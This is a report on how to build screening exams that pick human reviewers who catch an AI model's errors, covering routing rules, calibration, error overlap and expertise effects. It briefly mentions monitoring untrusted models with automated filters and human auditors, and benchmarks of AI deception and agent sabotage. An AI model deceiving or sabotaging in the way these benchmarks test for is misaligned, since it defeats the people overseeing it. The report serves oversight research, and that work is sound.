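# Choosing human reviewers who are right where an AI model is wrong: how to design the screening exam

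## How work is divided between a model and its reviewers

An organisation gives candidates a screening exam before they work as reviewers alongside an AI model. The work consists of separate cases that each have a right answer, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a transcript contains a lie, or whether a software agent's plan is safe. The model handles most cases, and reviewers either answer the ones it passes to them or check its answers. When the model is right, a reviewer can at best agree with it, so reviewers add value by being right where the model is wrong. Ordinary exams do not measure this directly, so the candidate who scores highest on ordinary cases may not be the best one to hire.

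Researchers call the goal complementarity. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define it as the conditions under which people and AI together outperform either alone. This standard is demanding because a team can outperform its people and still do worse than the model would alone.

### Three arrangements

Under routing, a rule sends some cases to a human reviewer and keeps the model's answer on the rest. Usually, the reviewer gets the cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The reviewer's ability on the other cases doesn't matter, because the reviewer never sees them. Machine-learning researchers study this arrangement as "selective prediction" and "learning to defer".

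Under checking, a reviewer sees every case with the model's answer and either accepts or changes that answer. The reviewer always decides the final answer, so they can do harm by accepting a wrong answer or by changing a right one to a wrong one. Seeing the model's answer may also sway the reviewer. Researchers call this over-reliance when people accept the model's advice even though it is wrong.

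The person and the model can also answer every case separately, with a rule combining their answers afterwards. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried three such rules in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The first puts both confidences on a common scale and takes the answer with the higher confidence. The second takes the person's answer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The third uses two small statistical models, one to estimate the chance that the person is right and the other to estimate the chance that the AI model is right. Each estimate is based on both confidences, and the rule takes the answer more likely to be right.

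Combining takes the most human work, because people answer every case. With a threshold rule, it produces the same final answers as routing, provided that people's answer to a case doesn't depend on which other cases they see. Researchers therefore collect human answers to every case once, then compute what many different routing rules would have achieved. In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues used "hybridization" for combining judgements that people and AI make separately, and "rater assistance" for giving people an AI helper while they judge.

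### The four possible outcomes

If people and a model have answered the same cases and a reliable answer key (the set of answers that count as correct) exists, each case falls into one of four cells: both right, only the people right, only the model right, or both wrong. Shi and colleagues collected such data on 3,957 questions from eight datasets relevant to AI safety. Paid raters from the online platform Prolific answered the questions, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the people's answer. The table compares these three-person committees, working without help, with Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The shares for "both right" and "both wrong" follow by subtraction from the figures that Shi and colleagues report.

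| Share of all questions | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Opportunity is the share of all cases on which the person is right and the model is wrong. Risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the model is right. The names make sense if you already have the model's answers and are thinking of replacing some of them with a person's.

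A perfect rule would pick the right answer whenever either the model or the people had it. Shi and colleagues call this an oracle router, and here it would score 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%. The model alone misses the 12.7% and the people alone miss the 15.5%, so choosing between their answers can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 12.7 points. No rule can get the remaining 22.0% right, because neither the model nor the people had the right answer.

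Opportunity is a poor description of a reviewer, however, since it also depends on how often the model fails. The same person paired with a better model has less left to correct. Two conditional measures separate the person from the model's error rate:

- q0 is the reviewer's accuracy on model-wrong cases, meaning cases on which the model's answer is incorrect. In the table it is 12.7 out of 34.7, or about 37%.
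- q1 is the reviewer's accuracy on cases that the model gets right. In the table it is 49.8 out of 65.3, or about 76%.

If the model's accuracy is *a*, the measures fit together as follows:

opportunity = (1 − *a*) × q0

risk = *a* × (1 − q1)

reviewer's overall accuracy = *a* × q1 + (1 − *a*) × q0

The last line shows why an ordinary exam can rank candidates in the wrong order. If the model is right nine times in ten, q1 has a weight of 0.9 in a candidate's expected score on ordinary cases and q0 has a weight of only 0.1, so the candidate with the higher score may do worse on the cases the model gets wrong.

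People answered 37% of the questions the model got wrong correctly (q0), against 76% of those it got right (q1). If their mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, q0 and q1 would both equal their overall accuracy of 62.5%, and the opportunity would be about 21.7% of all questions instead of 12.7%. Questions the model gets wrong evidently tend to be hard for people too. Even so, Shi and colleagues found on held-out questions that people recruited from Prolific's pool of "AI taskers" complemented a model better than a second model did. The errors of people and a model correlated at 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. A perfect choice between people and a model would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%, against 74.9% for a perfect choice between the two models.

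How much the reviewers contributed varied with the subject. The opportunity was relatively large on questions about deceptive behaviour by AI systems, while the risk was large on questions about bias and fairness. So q0 describes a person working with a particular model on a particular kind of case, and the same person's q0 can differ between jobs.

### Confidence and calibration

Live work has no answer key, so a routing rule usually relies on the model's confidence to identify cases where the model may be wrong. Developers can estimate that confidence by prompting the model for a number, or by running the model many times on the same case and counting how often the runs agree.

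A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should be right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Raw confidence is often miscalibrated, and researchers then fit a curve to past cases that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. But calibration alone does not make confidence useful for deciding which cases a person should see. A model that is right on 80% of cases and assigns exactly 80% confidence to each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help with that decision because it is the same for every case.

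Routing depends on discrimination, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to improve this measure because it largely preserves their order.

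Routing on signals this weak loses most of the possible gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling and human–model pairing, Shi and colleagues found that routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone, even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found only a small gain from routing with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers.

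It helps to distinguish model-wrong cases, which the model gets wrong, from model-hard cases, which it is likely to get wrong, judging by repeated runs or calibrated confidence. Routing by confidence sends model-hard cases to reviewers. The model gets many of these right, however, and the errors it makes with high confidence never reach a reviewer.

### A worked case: checking facts

The clearest success for routing comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users' prompts, each with a reference label of "accurate" or "inaccurate" from high-quality human raters. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence and reaches a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with a faulty format, and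 took the most common verdict as the model's answer. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

Separately, 475 people from Prolific rated the same sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote 80.6%, and the model 87.7%. Overall accuracy alone seems to give little reason to involve people.

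People did better than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model. When Jain and colleagues used the people's answers on those sentences and the model's on all the others, accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The gain was about 1.6 points, or some 30 sentences, because the 280 sentences are 14.6% of the set and people did 10.8 points better on them.

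The same figures show how much the rule left untouched. The model made about 236 errors in all, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 routed sentences. More than half of its mistakes came with a confidence above the threshold, where no reviewer would have seen them. Nor were the routed cases all errors, since the model was right on three in five. A reviewer on this job therefore needs a high q0 and also a decent q1 on the routed cases. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right on 61.5% of the routed sentences that the model had wrong and on 71.3% of those it had right. (That the second figure equals the majority-vote result above is a coincidence.)

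Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 from the small group that gave the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences. The 89.3% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the statistical test in favour of the combination (p = 0.012) doesn't adjust for the choice. But the combination beat the model alone across a range of thresholds below 0.74, and the 0.62 threshold gave 90.3% with new ratings of the same sentences by more practised raters from the same pool.

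Unlike Jain and colleagues, Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%. Their gain was 0.4 points, compared with 1.6 for Jain and colleagues. The difference can't all be attributed to how the thresholds were set, because Xu's participants trailed the model by 19 points overall and Jain's by only seven.

Jain and colleagues filtered their raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, so the 71.3% was achieved without the kind of screening exam this report discusses. If the raters had judged 80% of the routed sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been about 90.5% with the same model and threshold.

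### Why the choice of reviewers matters for AI oversight

Fact-checking is one form of AI oversight, in which people judge whether a system's output or behaviour is acceptable. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of the training meant to make models behave as people want, from curating data to auditing finished systems. If a reviewer lets an error through during training, the next version of the model may learn to repeat it, because the developer uses the reviewer's judgement as a signal of what is good.

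*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda within the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, describes a second use of routing. Developers who do not fully trust a model can use automated filters to monitor its actions and flag suspicious ones. AISI expects that human auditors will have to confirm any response with significant downsides. The stakes are far higher than a mislabelled sentence, and the auditors may have to review unfamiliar code.

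According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, even the best experts know only one narrow area, while the tasks that most need supervision draw on several. Hiring the most eminent specialists therefore does not guarantee reliable review. A strong general record is also weak evidence that a person will be right on the cases where a model fails.

Researchers at DeepMind and AISI have asked questions close to this one. Bridgers and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to identify the skills and knowledge unique to humans or to AIs, and how to tell when one's judgement is more reliable than the other's. Their question compares people in general with AI in general, not one candidate reviewer with another. AISI asks a closer question, whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to the judgements of poorly calibrated raters or pooled the judgements of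 several raters. Weighting is a mild form of selection, since a weight of zero amounts to rejection. But these raters already have the job, and the criterion is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated rater may still be no better than the model at finding the right answer.

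## Why the best scorer on ordinary cases can be the wrong choice

A candidate's score on an ordinary exam averages their accuracy where the model is right (q1) and where it is wrong (q0), weighted by how often each happens on ordinary cases. Reviewers usually work on cases where the model is right less often, so q0 counts for more, and the candidate with the higher exam score can be the less accurate reviewer on those cases.

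### A reviewer's accuracy on any set of cases

The formula for a reviewer's overall accuracy also applies to any smaller set of cases, with *m* as the model's accuracy on that set:

reviewer's accuracy = *m* × q1 + (1 − *m*) × q0

On routed cases *m* is lower than on all cases, so q0 counts for more.

Suppose candidate A has a q1 of 95% and a q0 of 30%, while candidate B has a q1 of 85% and a q0 of 55%. The model is right on 85% of all cases, so an exam made of ordinary cases should give A 85.25% (0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 30) and B 80.5% (0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 55). Most employers would hire A. But if reviewers will see only routed cases, and the model is right on 60% of those, A scores 69% at work and B scores 73%.

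The order changes at some value of *m* between 60% and 85%. A leads by 10 points on cases the model gets right, and B leads by 25 points on cases it gets wrong. They tie when 10 × *m* = 25 × (1 − *m*), which gives *m* = 25/35, or about 71.4%. For any two candidates who each lead on one measure:

switching point = lead on q0 ÷ (lead on q0 + the other candidate's lead on q1)

If one candidate leads on both measures, there is no switching point and that candidate is the better choice on every set of cases.

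| Model's accuracy on the cases | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56.0% | 67.0% | B |
| 60% | 69.0% | 73.0% | B |
| 71.4% | 76.4% | 76.4% | A and B tie |
| 80% | 82.0% | 79.0% | A |
| 85% | 85.25% | 80.5% | A |
| 90% | 88.5% | 82.0% | the model alone |

### What the calculation assumes

The example uses the same q0 and q1 for routed cases as for all cases, and this may be wrong. Routed cases are the ones where the model was unsure, and whatever made them hard for the model may also make them hard for people. But people may also catch the model's errors more easily when it was unsure, because its confident errors often look plausible. Such differences can change the ranking. If A's q0 on routed cases were 40% instead of 30%, A would score 73% there and tie with B.

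Such cases can be hard. In a study by Xu and colleagues, the model was right on 37.7% of the 122 test questions where it had low confidence. The highest human score was 38.3%, from people who saw the model's two leading answers. Someone with B's q1 and q0 would have scored about 66% on a set with that *m*, so these people must have been far below B on at least one of the two measures. An employer who measured B on easier material and then applied the formula could greatly overestimate B's score on cases like these.

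One way to avoid the assumption is to measure people's accuracy separately at each level of the model's confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this for people who judged whether statements were true or false. It estimated how likely a person is to classify a statement correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true. Because that probability is calibrated, the AI's confidence in its own verdict equals its chance of being right, and can be compared directly with the person's accuracy. Where the person is more accurate, the case should go to the person.

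Agarwal and colleagues averaged over their participants, but an employer could estimate the same curve for each candidate. Two candidates' curves may cross, as A's and B's scores do in the table, so the employer needs to compare them only over the range of confidence where people will do the work.

### The right hire depends on the routing

A reviewer also has to do better than the model on the cases they take over. Shi and colleagues express the combined system's accuracy as the model's accuracy, plus the share of all cases where routing replaces a wrong answer with a right one, minus the share where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

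Suppose the model gets 850 of 1,000 cases right. The rule sends 200 of the cases to a reviewer, and the model is right on 120 of those. Reviewer A corrects 24 of the 80 errors but changes 6 of the 120 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 18. Reviewer B corrects 44 errors but changes 18 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 26. The system is right on 86.8% of cases with A and 87.6% with B.

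If there were no routing and the reviewer's answers replaced the model's on all 1,000 cases, B would on average correct 82.5 of the model's 150 errors but turn 127.5 of its 850 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 80.5%. A would correct 45 errors and introduce 42.5, so A would be the better hire, though neither candidate would improve accuracy much.

The limit for each candidate follows from the same count. A reviewer improves on the model only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil, which requires:

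*m* < q0 ÷ (q0 + 1 − q1)

The limit is 85.7% for A and 78.6% for B. An organisation that hires B should therefore stop sending cases to the reviewer at a lower model accuracy than one that hires A. When model accuracy is between 71.4% and 78.6%, both candidates improve on the model, but A improves on it more. An employer who sets the routing rule before hiring may miss a better pairing of rule and reviewer.

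*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for machines. In its model, a person decides whether to handle each case or hand it to a machine. The person and the machine each see only some features of the case, so each must treat many different cases alike. Together they can perform arbitrarily worse with the machine that is most accurate on its own than with one designed for the cases people hand to it.

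Their example is a software agent that books flights. If users never trust it with business trips, the designer does better to ignore those trips and improve the agent on personal ones. Users may then give the improved agent a different set of bookings, so the designer has to redesign it again. Repeating this leads to a design that no small change improves, though a quite different design may still be better. Employers face the same circularity when they choose a reviewer to suit a routing rule and then adjust the rule to suit the reviewer. But they have less freedom than the designer because they can only choose among the people who apply.

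How much the choice between A and B matters also depends on how good the model is. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy automated the cases where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was confident and gave people the rest. The researchers then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. The best policy still gave people a much smaller but substantial share of cases, and it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. On a task like this, the choice between A and B may soon matter very little.

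### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting right answers treats a missed model error and an overturned right answer as equally bad. If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a wrongly overturned answer, B's lead on q0 counts *k* times as much, and the switching point becomes:

25*k* ÷ (25*k* + 10)

If a missed error counts as five units of loss and an overturned right answer as one (*k* = 5), the model accuracy below which B is a better choice than A rises from 71.4% to 92.6%. The model is 85% accurate on ordinary cases, so B is the better choice even without routing. Over 1,000 of these cases, the total loss is 750 units for the model alone, 567.5 with A's answers and 465 with B's, even though B lowers accuracy from 85% to 80.5%.

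If a wrongly overturned answer is instead five times as harmful as a missed error, the switching point falls to 33.3% and A is a better choice than B for the 200 routed cases. But neither is worth using there, because the model's own answers result in 80 units of harm, compared with 86 for A's and 126 for B's.

In many jobs, the harm from a mistake also depends on its direction. A reviewer of a software agent's plans can approve an unsafe plan or block a safe one, and approving the unsafe plan is usually much worse. A reviewer who misses the model's error can make either mistake, depending on whether the model wrongly approved or wrongly blocked the plan. A single q0 does not distinguish these cases, so the employer would need one q0 for unsafe plans that the model approved and another for safe plans that it blocked.

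*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) found that a human-AI team gained most when the AI's balance between false alarms and missed cases complemented that of its users. Developers can tune a model to avoid false alarms, as they might in criminal justice, or to avoid missed cases, as they might in medical diagnosis. The finding suggests that a model inclined to approve too much needs a reviewer inclined to object, but an ordinary exam might mark that reviewer down for false alarms.

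### Why the errors of experts and a model may overlap

The figures for A and B are invented, and they illustrate a reversal but not what could cause one. One proposed cause is that the model learned from people like A. Developers often train models on labels from experts, and such a model learns the cues that the experts use. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* notes that models trained this way approximate their users' behaviour in aggregate, and that the labels may not contain enough information to train a model that fills the gaps in people's judgement.

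Suppose experienced fact-checkers tend to believe a sentence that gives an exact date and names an official source. Such sentences are usually true, so the model learns to trust them too, and a candidate who trusts them does well on an exam. When the date is wrong, both the model and the candidate miss the error. Someone who uses a different method, perhaps one that is slower and less reliable on easy sentences, may catch it.

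This explanation fits best when a model has learned to imitate the candidates' profession. It applies less to a model that searches for evidence, or one that was rewarded in training for correct answers that were not labelled by human judgement. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* presents the problem as a potential challenge for developers and does not show that the most expert people overlap most with a model.

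Another possible cause is that answering a case and checking an answer are different skills. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates them in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI. The worker checks the AI's output and, if they notice an error, redoes the task without relying on that output. The chance of correcting an AI error is therefore the chance of noticing it multiplied by the chance of then getting the task right.

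Suppose reviewer A does about 85% of tasks correctly alone but notices only 35% of the model's errors, and so corrects about 30% of them. Reviewer B does about 80% of tasks correctly alone but notices 69% of the errors, and so corrects about 55%. An exam in which candidates only answer questions would measure the 85% and the 80%, but not the large difference in noticing errors.

Noticing errors also takes effort, and in this model workers choose how much effort to make. A small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or accepts everything, even if the worker is rational and knows how good the AI is. A reviewer's q0 therefore depends partly on incentives. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that workers never overturn a right answer, so it leaves out half of the comparison between A and B.

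### How the model's failures select the cases

A reviewer who sees only what the model couldn't handle faces an unusual mix of problems. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), an economics paper on the value of human labour, models an organisation in which machines try each problem first and refer their failures to people. Every attempt takes the same amount of time. Machine time is plentiful and human time is scarce, so people receive the whole gain from the arrangement. Under these assumptions, a person's wage equals q0, the probability that the person solves a problem given that the machine has failed on it.

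How q0 relates to an ordinary exam score depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Suppose first that knowledge has one dimension, so that everyone can solve all problems up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Out of every 100 problems, the machine solves the easiest 85. A candidate who solves 90 gets 5 of the 15 that the machine misses, which is a q0 of 33%. A candidate who solves 95 gets 10 of the 15, which is a q0 of 67%. An ordinary exam ranks these two candidates correctly but understates the difference in the value of their work, since a 5-point gap in exam scores corresponds to a 33-point gap in q0.

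Ide and Talamàs focus mainly on knowledge with two dimensions, where the machine is stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. A problem has a difficulty in each dimension, and a solver needs enough knowledge in both. They assume all people have the same knowledge, but their formula can also compare candidates whose knowledge differs.

Suppose the two dimensions are technical and local knowledge, and that difficulties in each are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The machine has 0.9 technical and 0.5 local knowledge, so it solves 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of problems. Candidate C has 0.85 and 0.6, and candidate D has 0.5 and 0.9.

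| | Accuracy on all problems | Share of all problems that only this person can solve | q0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (technical 0.85, local 0.6) | 51% | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| D (technical 0.5, local 0.9) | 45% | 20% | 36.4% |

C scores highest on the ordinary exam but is less than half as useful as D on the problems the machine gets wrong. C's strength is technical knowledge, and the machine already solves most of the problems that technical knowledge can solve. The problems it gets wrong tend to require local knowledge, where D is strong.

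The gap widens if people can build on the machine's partial work, which Ide and Talamàs call knowledge integration. With perfect integration, a person's own technical knowledge no longer matters, because they use the machine's and add their own local knowledge. D's q0 rises to 65.5% and C's only to 16.4%. Ide and Talamàs doubt that organisations can fully achieve integration with current AI, and cite the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI tools have been bad at producing partial progress.

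Improving the machine can also change how useful a candidate is. If the machine's local knowledge rises from 0.5 to 0.6, C's q0 drops to zero because the machine can now solve everything that C can, while D's q0 falls only from 36.4% to 32.6%. If the machine's technical knowledge improves instead, q0 rises slightly for both candidates, because the machine stops referring some problems that neither could have solved.

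The model leaves out much of what makes reviewing difficult. Its machines always detect their own failures, so *m* is zero on the referred problems and q1 doesn't matter. Real routing rules are much less accurate, so q1 matters too. The example of C and D shows that different kinds of knowledge can produce a reversal, but not that real candidates differ enough in this way to matter.

### Can experience itself get in the way?

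Practised habits may also keep a person from finding solutions that need a different method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In the original experiment, people had to measure out a quantity of water with jugs of known sizes. After solving five problems by the same method, they got a similar-looking one that needed another method. Many said it had no solution, though people who had skipped the first five solved it easily.

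Chess allows a stricter test, because players have ratings and judges can establish which move is best. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong players positions with a familiar winning idea and a better but less familiar one. Many missed the better one. They did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who had seen a version without the familiar idea. That is a large drop, but the two groups faced different positions. Reviewers competing for the same job would face the same cases, so the more relevant comparison is among players who all saw the familiar idea. In that group, the more expert players were less likely to miss the better one.

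Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 expert players with 17 unrated club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. In one position, the familiar move was good but another was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, so the experts were neither better nor worse than the club players at resisting it. The other nine experts all found one of the best moves. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert and most of the club players avoided it.

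So the danger seems greatest when the habitual answer is nearly right. An AI model's answer that looks professional but contains a subtle mistake is a similar case. But Sheridan and Reingold tested only one position of this kind, and the equal results for experts and novices, 8 out of 17 in each group, can't rule out a sizeable difference between them.

A second look may not help a reviewer whose first impression is wrong. Eye-movement recordings of chess players suggest why. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that a player's first idea draws attention to information that supports it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives. A reviewer with a strong first impression may likewise sincerely report having considered other answers without really having done so.

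Other research comes closer to a true reversal. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) describes three experiments with word puzzles and argues that knowledge of a field can keep people searching in the wrong place. Researchers can write such puzzles so that, for example, knowledge of baseball suggests a wrong answer, which people who know little about baseball don't have to overcome. But these puzzles are designed to mislead experts, and a model's errors need not have the same structure.

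*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes a more realistic case. When researchers introduced new tax rules, experienced practitioners performed worse because the rules interfered with their reasoning, while introductory students learned quickly and improved. A model trained before a rule change could make the same errors as the practitioners. But the students may not have overtaken the practitioners, so this case also doesn't show that an employer should hire the students.

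### The case for general ability

The simplest objection to all these explanations is that able people tend to be better at everything. If candidates with a higher q0 also have a higher q1, an ordinary exam picks the right people, and it costs less to build because it doesn't require a collection of model errors.

A quantity that Shi and colleagues call excess joint error makes the disagreement precise. It is the share of cases on which the person and the model are both wrong, minus the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Write *h* for the person's overall accuracy, *a* for the model's, and *C* for the excess joint error. Their equations can be rearranged to give:

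q0 = *h* − *C* ÷ (1 − *a*)

General ability increases q0 by raising *h*, but shared errors reduce it by raising *C*. In the first example, A's overall accuracy is 85.25%, and shared errors reduce this by 55.25 points, giving a q0 of 30%. B's overall accuracy is 80.5%, but shared errors reduce it by only 25.5 points, giving a q0 of 55%. B's q0 is higher only because the difference in these reductions is larger than A's lead in overall accuracy.

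When the model is good, 1 − *a* is small, so a modest difference in overlap has a large effect on q0. A's excess joint error is about 8.3% of all cases and B's is about 3.8%. Dividing this 4.5-point gap by the 15% of cases that the model gets wrong gives a difference of almost 30 points in q0. A reversal therefore requires candidates to differ in how much their errors overlap with the model's, but A and B don't have to make mostly different mistakes across all cases. Shi and colleagues found a low q0 for three-person committees, which shows that people's errors overlap with a model's on average, but not whether the overlap varies much from person to person.

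Even a weak link between q0 and q1 helps the ordinary exam. The table shows the correlations when candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points for q1 and 12 points for q0. The calculation ignores chance variation in exam scores, and the model's accuracy is still 85% on all cases and 60% on routed ones. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank candidates identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

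| Correlation between q1 and q0 | Ordinary score with routed score | Ordinary score with q0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

If q1 and q0 are unrelated, the ordinary exam is a good guide to performance on the routed cases, because q1 applies to 60% of them. Pairs like A and B would exist, but an employer who hired the top scorers would usually do well. The exam is a much poorer guide to q0, which matters most when missed errors do serious harm or when the routing rule sends people mostly model errors. If people who are better on the model's right answers tend to be worse on its wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.5, the ordinary score is almost useless for finding people with a high q0.

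## What the evidence says about reviewers on the model's errors

People as a group correct some of a model's errors, and individuals differ in the skills needed to do so. It is much less clear whether the candidates who do best on ordinary cases lose their lead on cases the model gets wrong. No known preprint tests this directly, though medical journals may contain such a test. The best indirect evidence supports using the ordinary exam to predict overall accuracy, but it has little bearing on q0.

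### How many errors people catch

In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided three-person committees had a q0 of about 37% with Sonnet as the model and 36% with Gemini. The committees were right and Gemini wrong on 13.2% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 14.2%. Both comparisons used the same committees, so they don't provide two separate samples of people, but the result evidently doesn't depend on one model.

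Shi and colleagues considered more than forty benchmarks and kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people had errors to correct. An employer whose model is right on 95% of cases would have an opportunity of less than 2% even if q0 stayed at 37%. q0 might be lower, because the few errors that a strong model still makes may be hard for everyone.

The results of the study by Xu and colleagues are less favourable. The study used 1,886 questions from nine sources and more than 420 participants, who answered without help in the baseline condition. The table shows the accuracy of single participants, the majority vote and GPT-5-mini on the test questions.

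| Task | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts that require a search) | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
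| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| All except SimpleQA | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People beat the model only on Hidden Agenda, by 50 questions to 49. Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA out of their routing experiments because the model made almost no errors on it.

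On the other eight tasks, the model got 31.1% of questions wrong. Dividing the opportunity of 8.9% by that share gives a q0 of about 29%, compared with a q1 of about 60%. If people's errors had been unrelated to the model's, the opportunity would have been 15.5%. In both studies, people were a little under 60% as accurate on the model's errors as on all questions.

These figures describe small groups, and a committee's q0 can be higher or lower than its members'. Voting helps when most people are right but hurts when most are wrong. If three people each independently have a 40% chance of being right on a question with two options, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time. On model-wrong cases the average person's accuracy is often below 50%, so an employer can't infer a single reviewer's q0 from a committee's.

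A q0 is also hard to judge without knowing what a guesser would have scored, which depends on the number of options. Someone who flips a coin on questions with two options has a q0 of 50%, which is higher than the committees achieved in either study. This doesn't necessarily mean that the committees did worse than chance, because both studies mixed question formats.

Even reviewers with medical training can be wrong on most of a model's errors. In an experiment with chest X-rays, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that clinicians working without AI were right on about 25% of the cases the AI got wrong.

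Shi and colleagues found that people's errors still overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do. This fits an older image-recognition study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, in which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked people and several neural networks to label 4,800 images, many blurred by added noise. They estimated that the underlying confidence in each label had a correlation of around 0.4 between a person and a network, and of 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Shi and colleagues used a different measure, the correlation between right and wrong answers.

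Even very different minds can be expected to make some of the same errors, because some cases are harder than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites as an example a 1986 software experiment in which independent teams wrote 27 versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and a language model's before it adopts the model. They know of no hospital that has published the four-cell breakdown for its own cases.

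### How a less accurate expert can add information

An expert who is less accurate than a model may still have useful information that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They applied it to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple formula that uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin level.

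The test first pairs patients who are identical, or nearly so, on all nine facts. Any algorithm that uses only those facts has to treat identical patients alike. For each pair, a computer swaps the physicians' two decisions with probability one half. It then counts how many decisions are wrong, and repeats the swapping and counting 1,000 times. If the physicians had no useful information beyond the nine facts, the swapped decisions should be about as good as the real ones. If the real decisions are nearly always better than the swapped ones, the physicians must have known something else, perhaps from talking to the patient.

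A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient in the pair and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who needed care. Such an uneven split would very rarely happen by chance.

Yet the physicians' decisions were right for only 55% of the 3,617 patients. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it, and most of their errors were unnecessary admissions. But they admitted 99% of the patients who needed care, while the rule would have admitted 73%. This caution lowers their accuracy but doesn't count against them in the test, which depends only on whether physicians can tell apart patients the algorithm can't distinguish.

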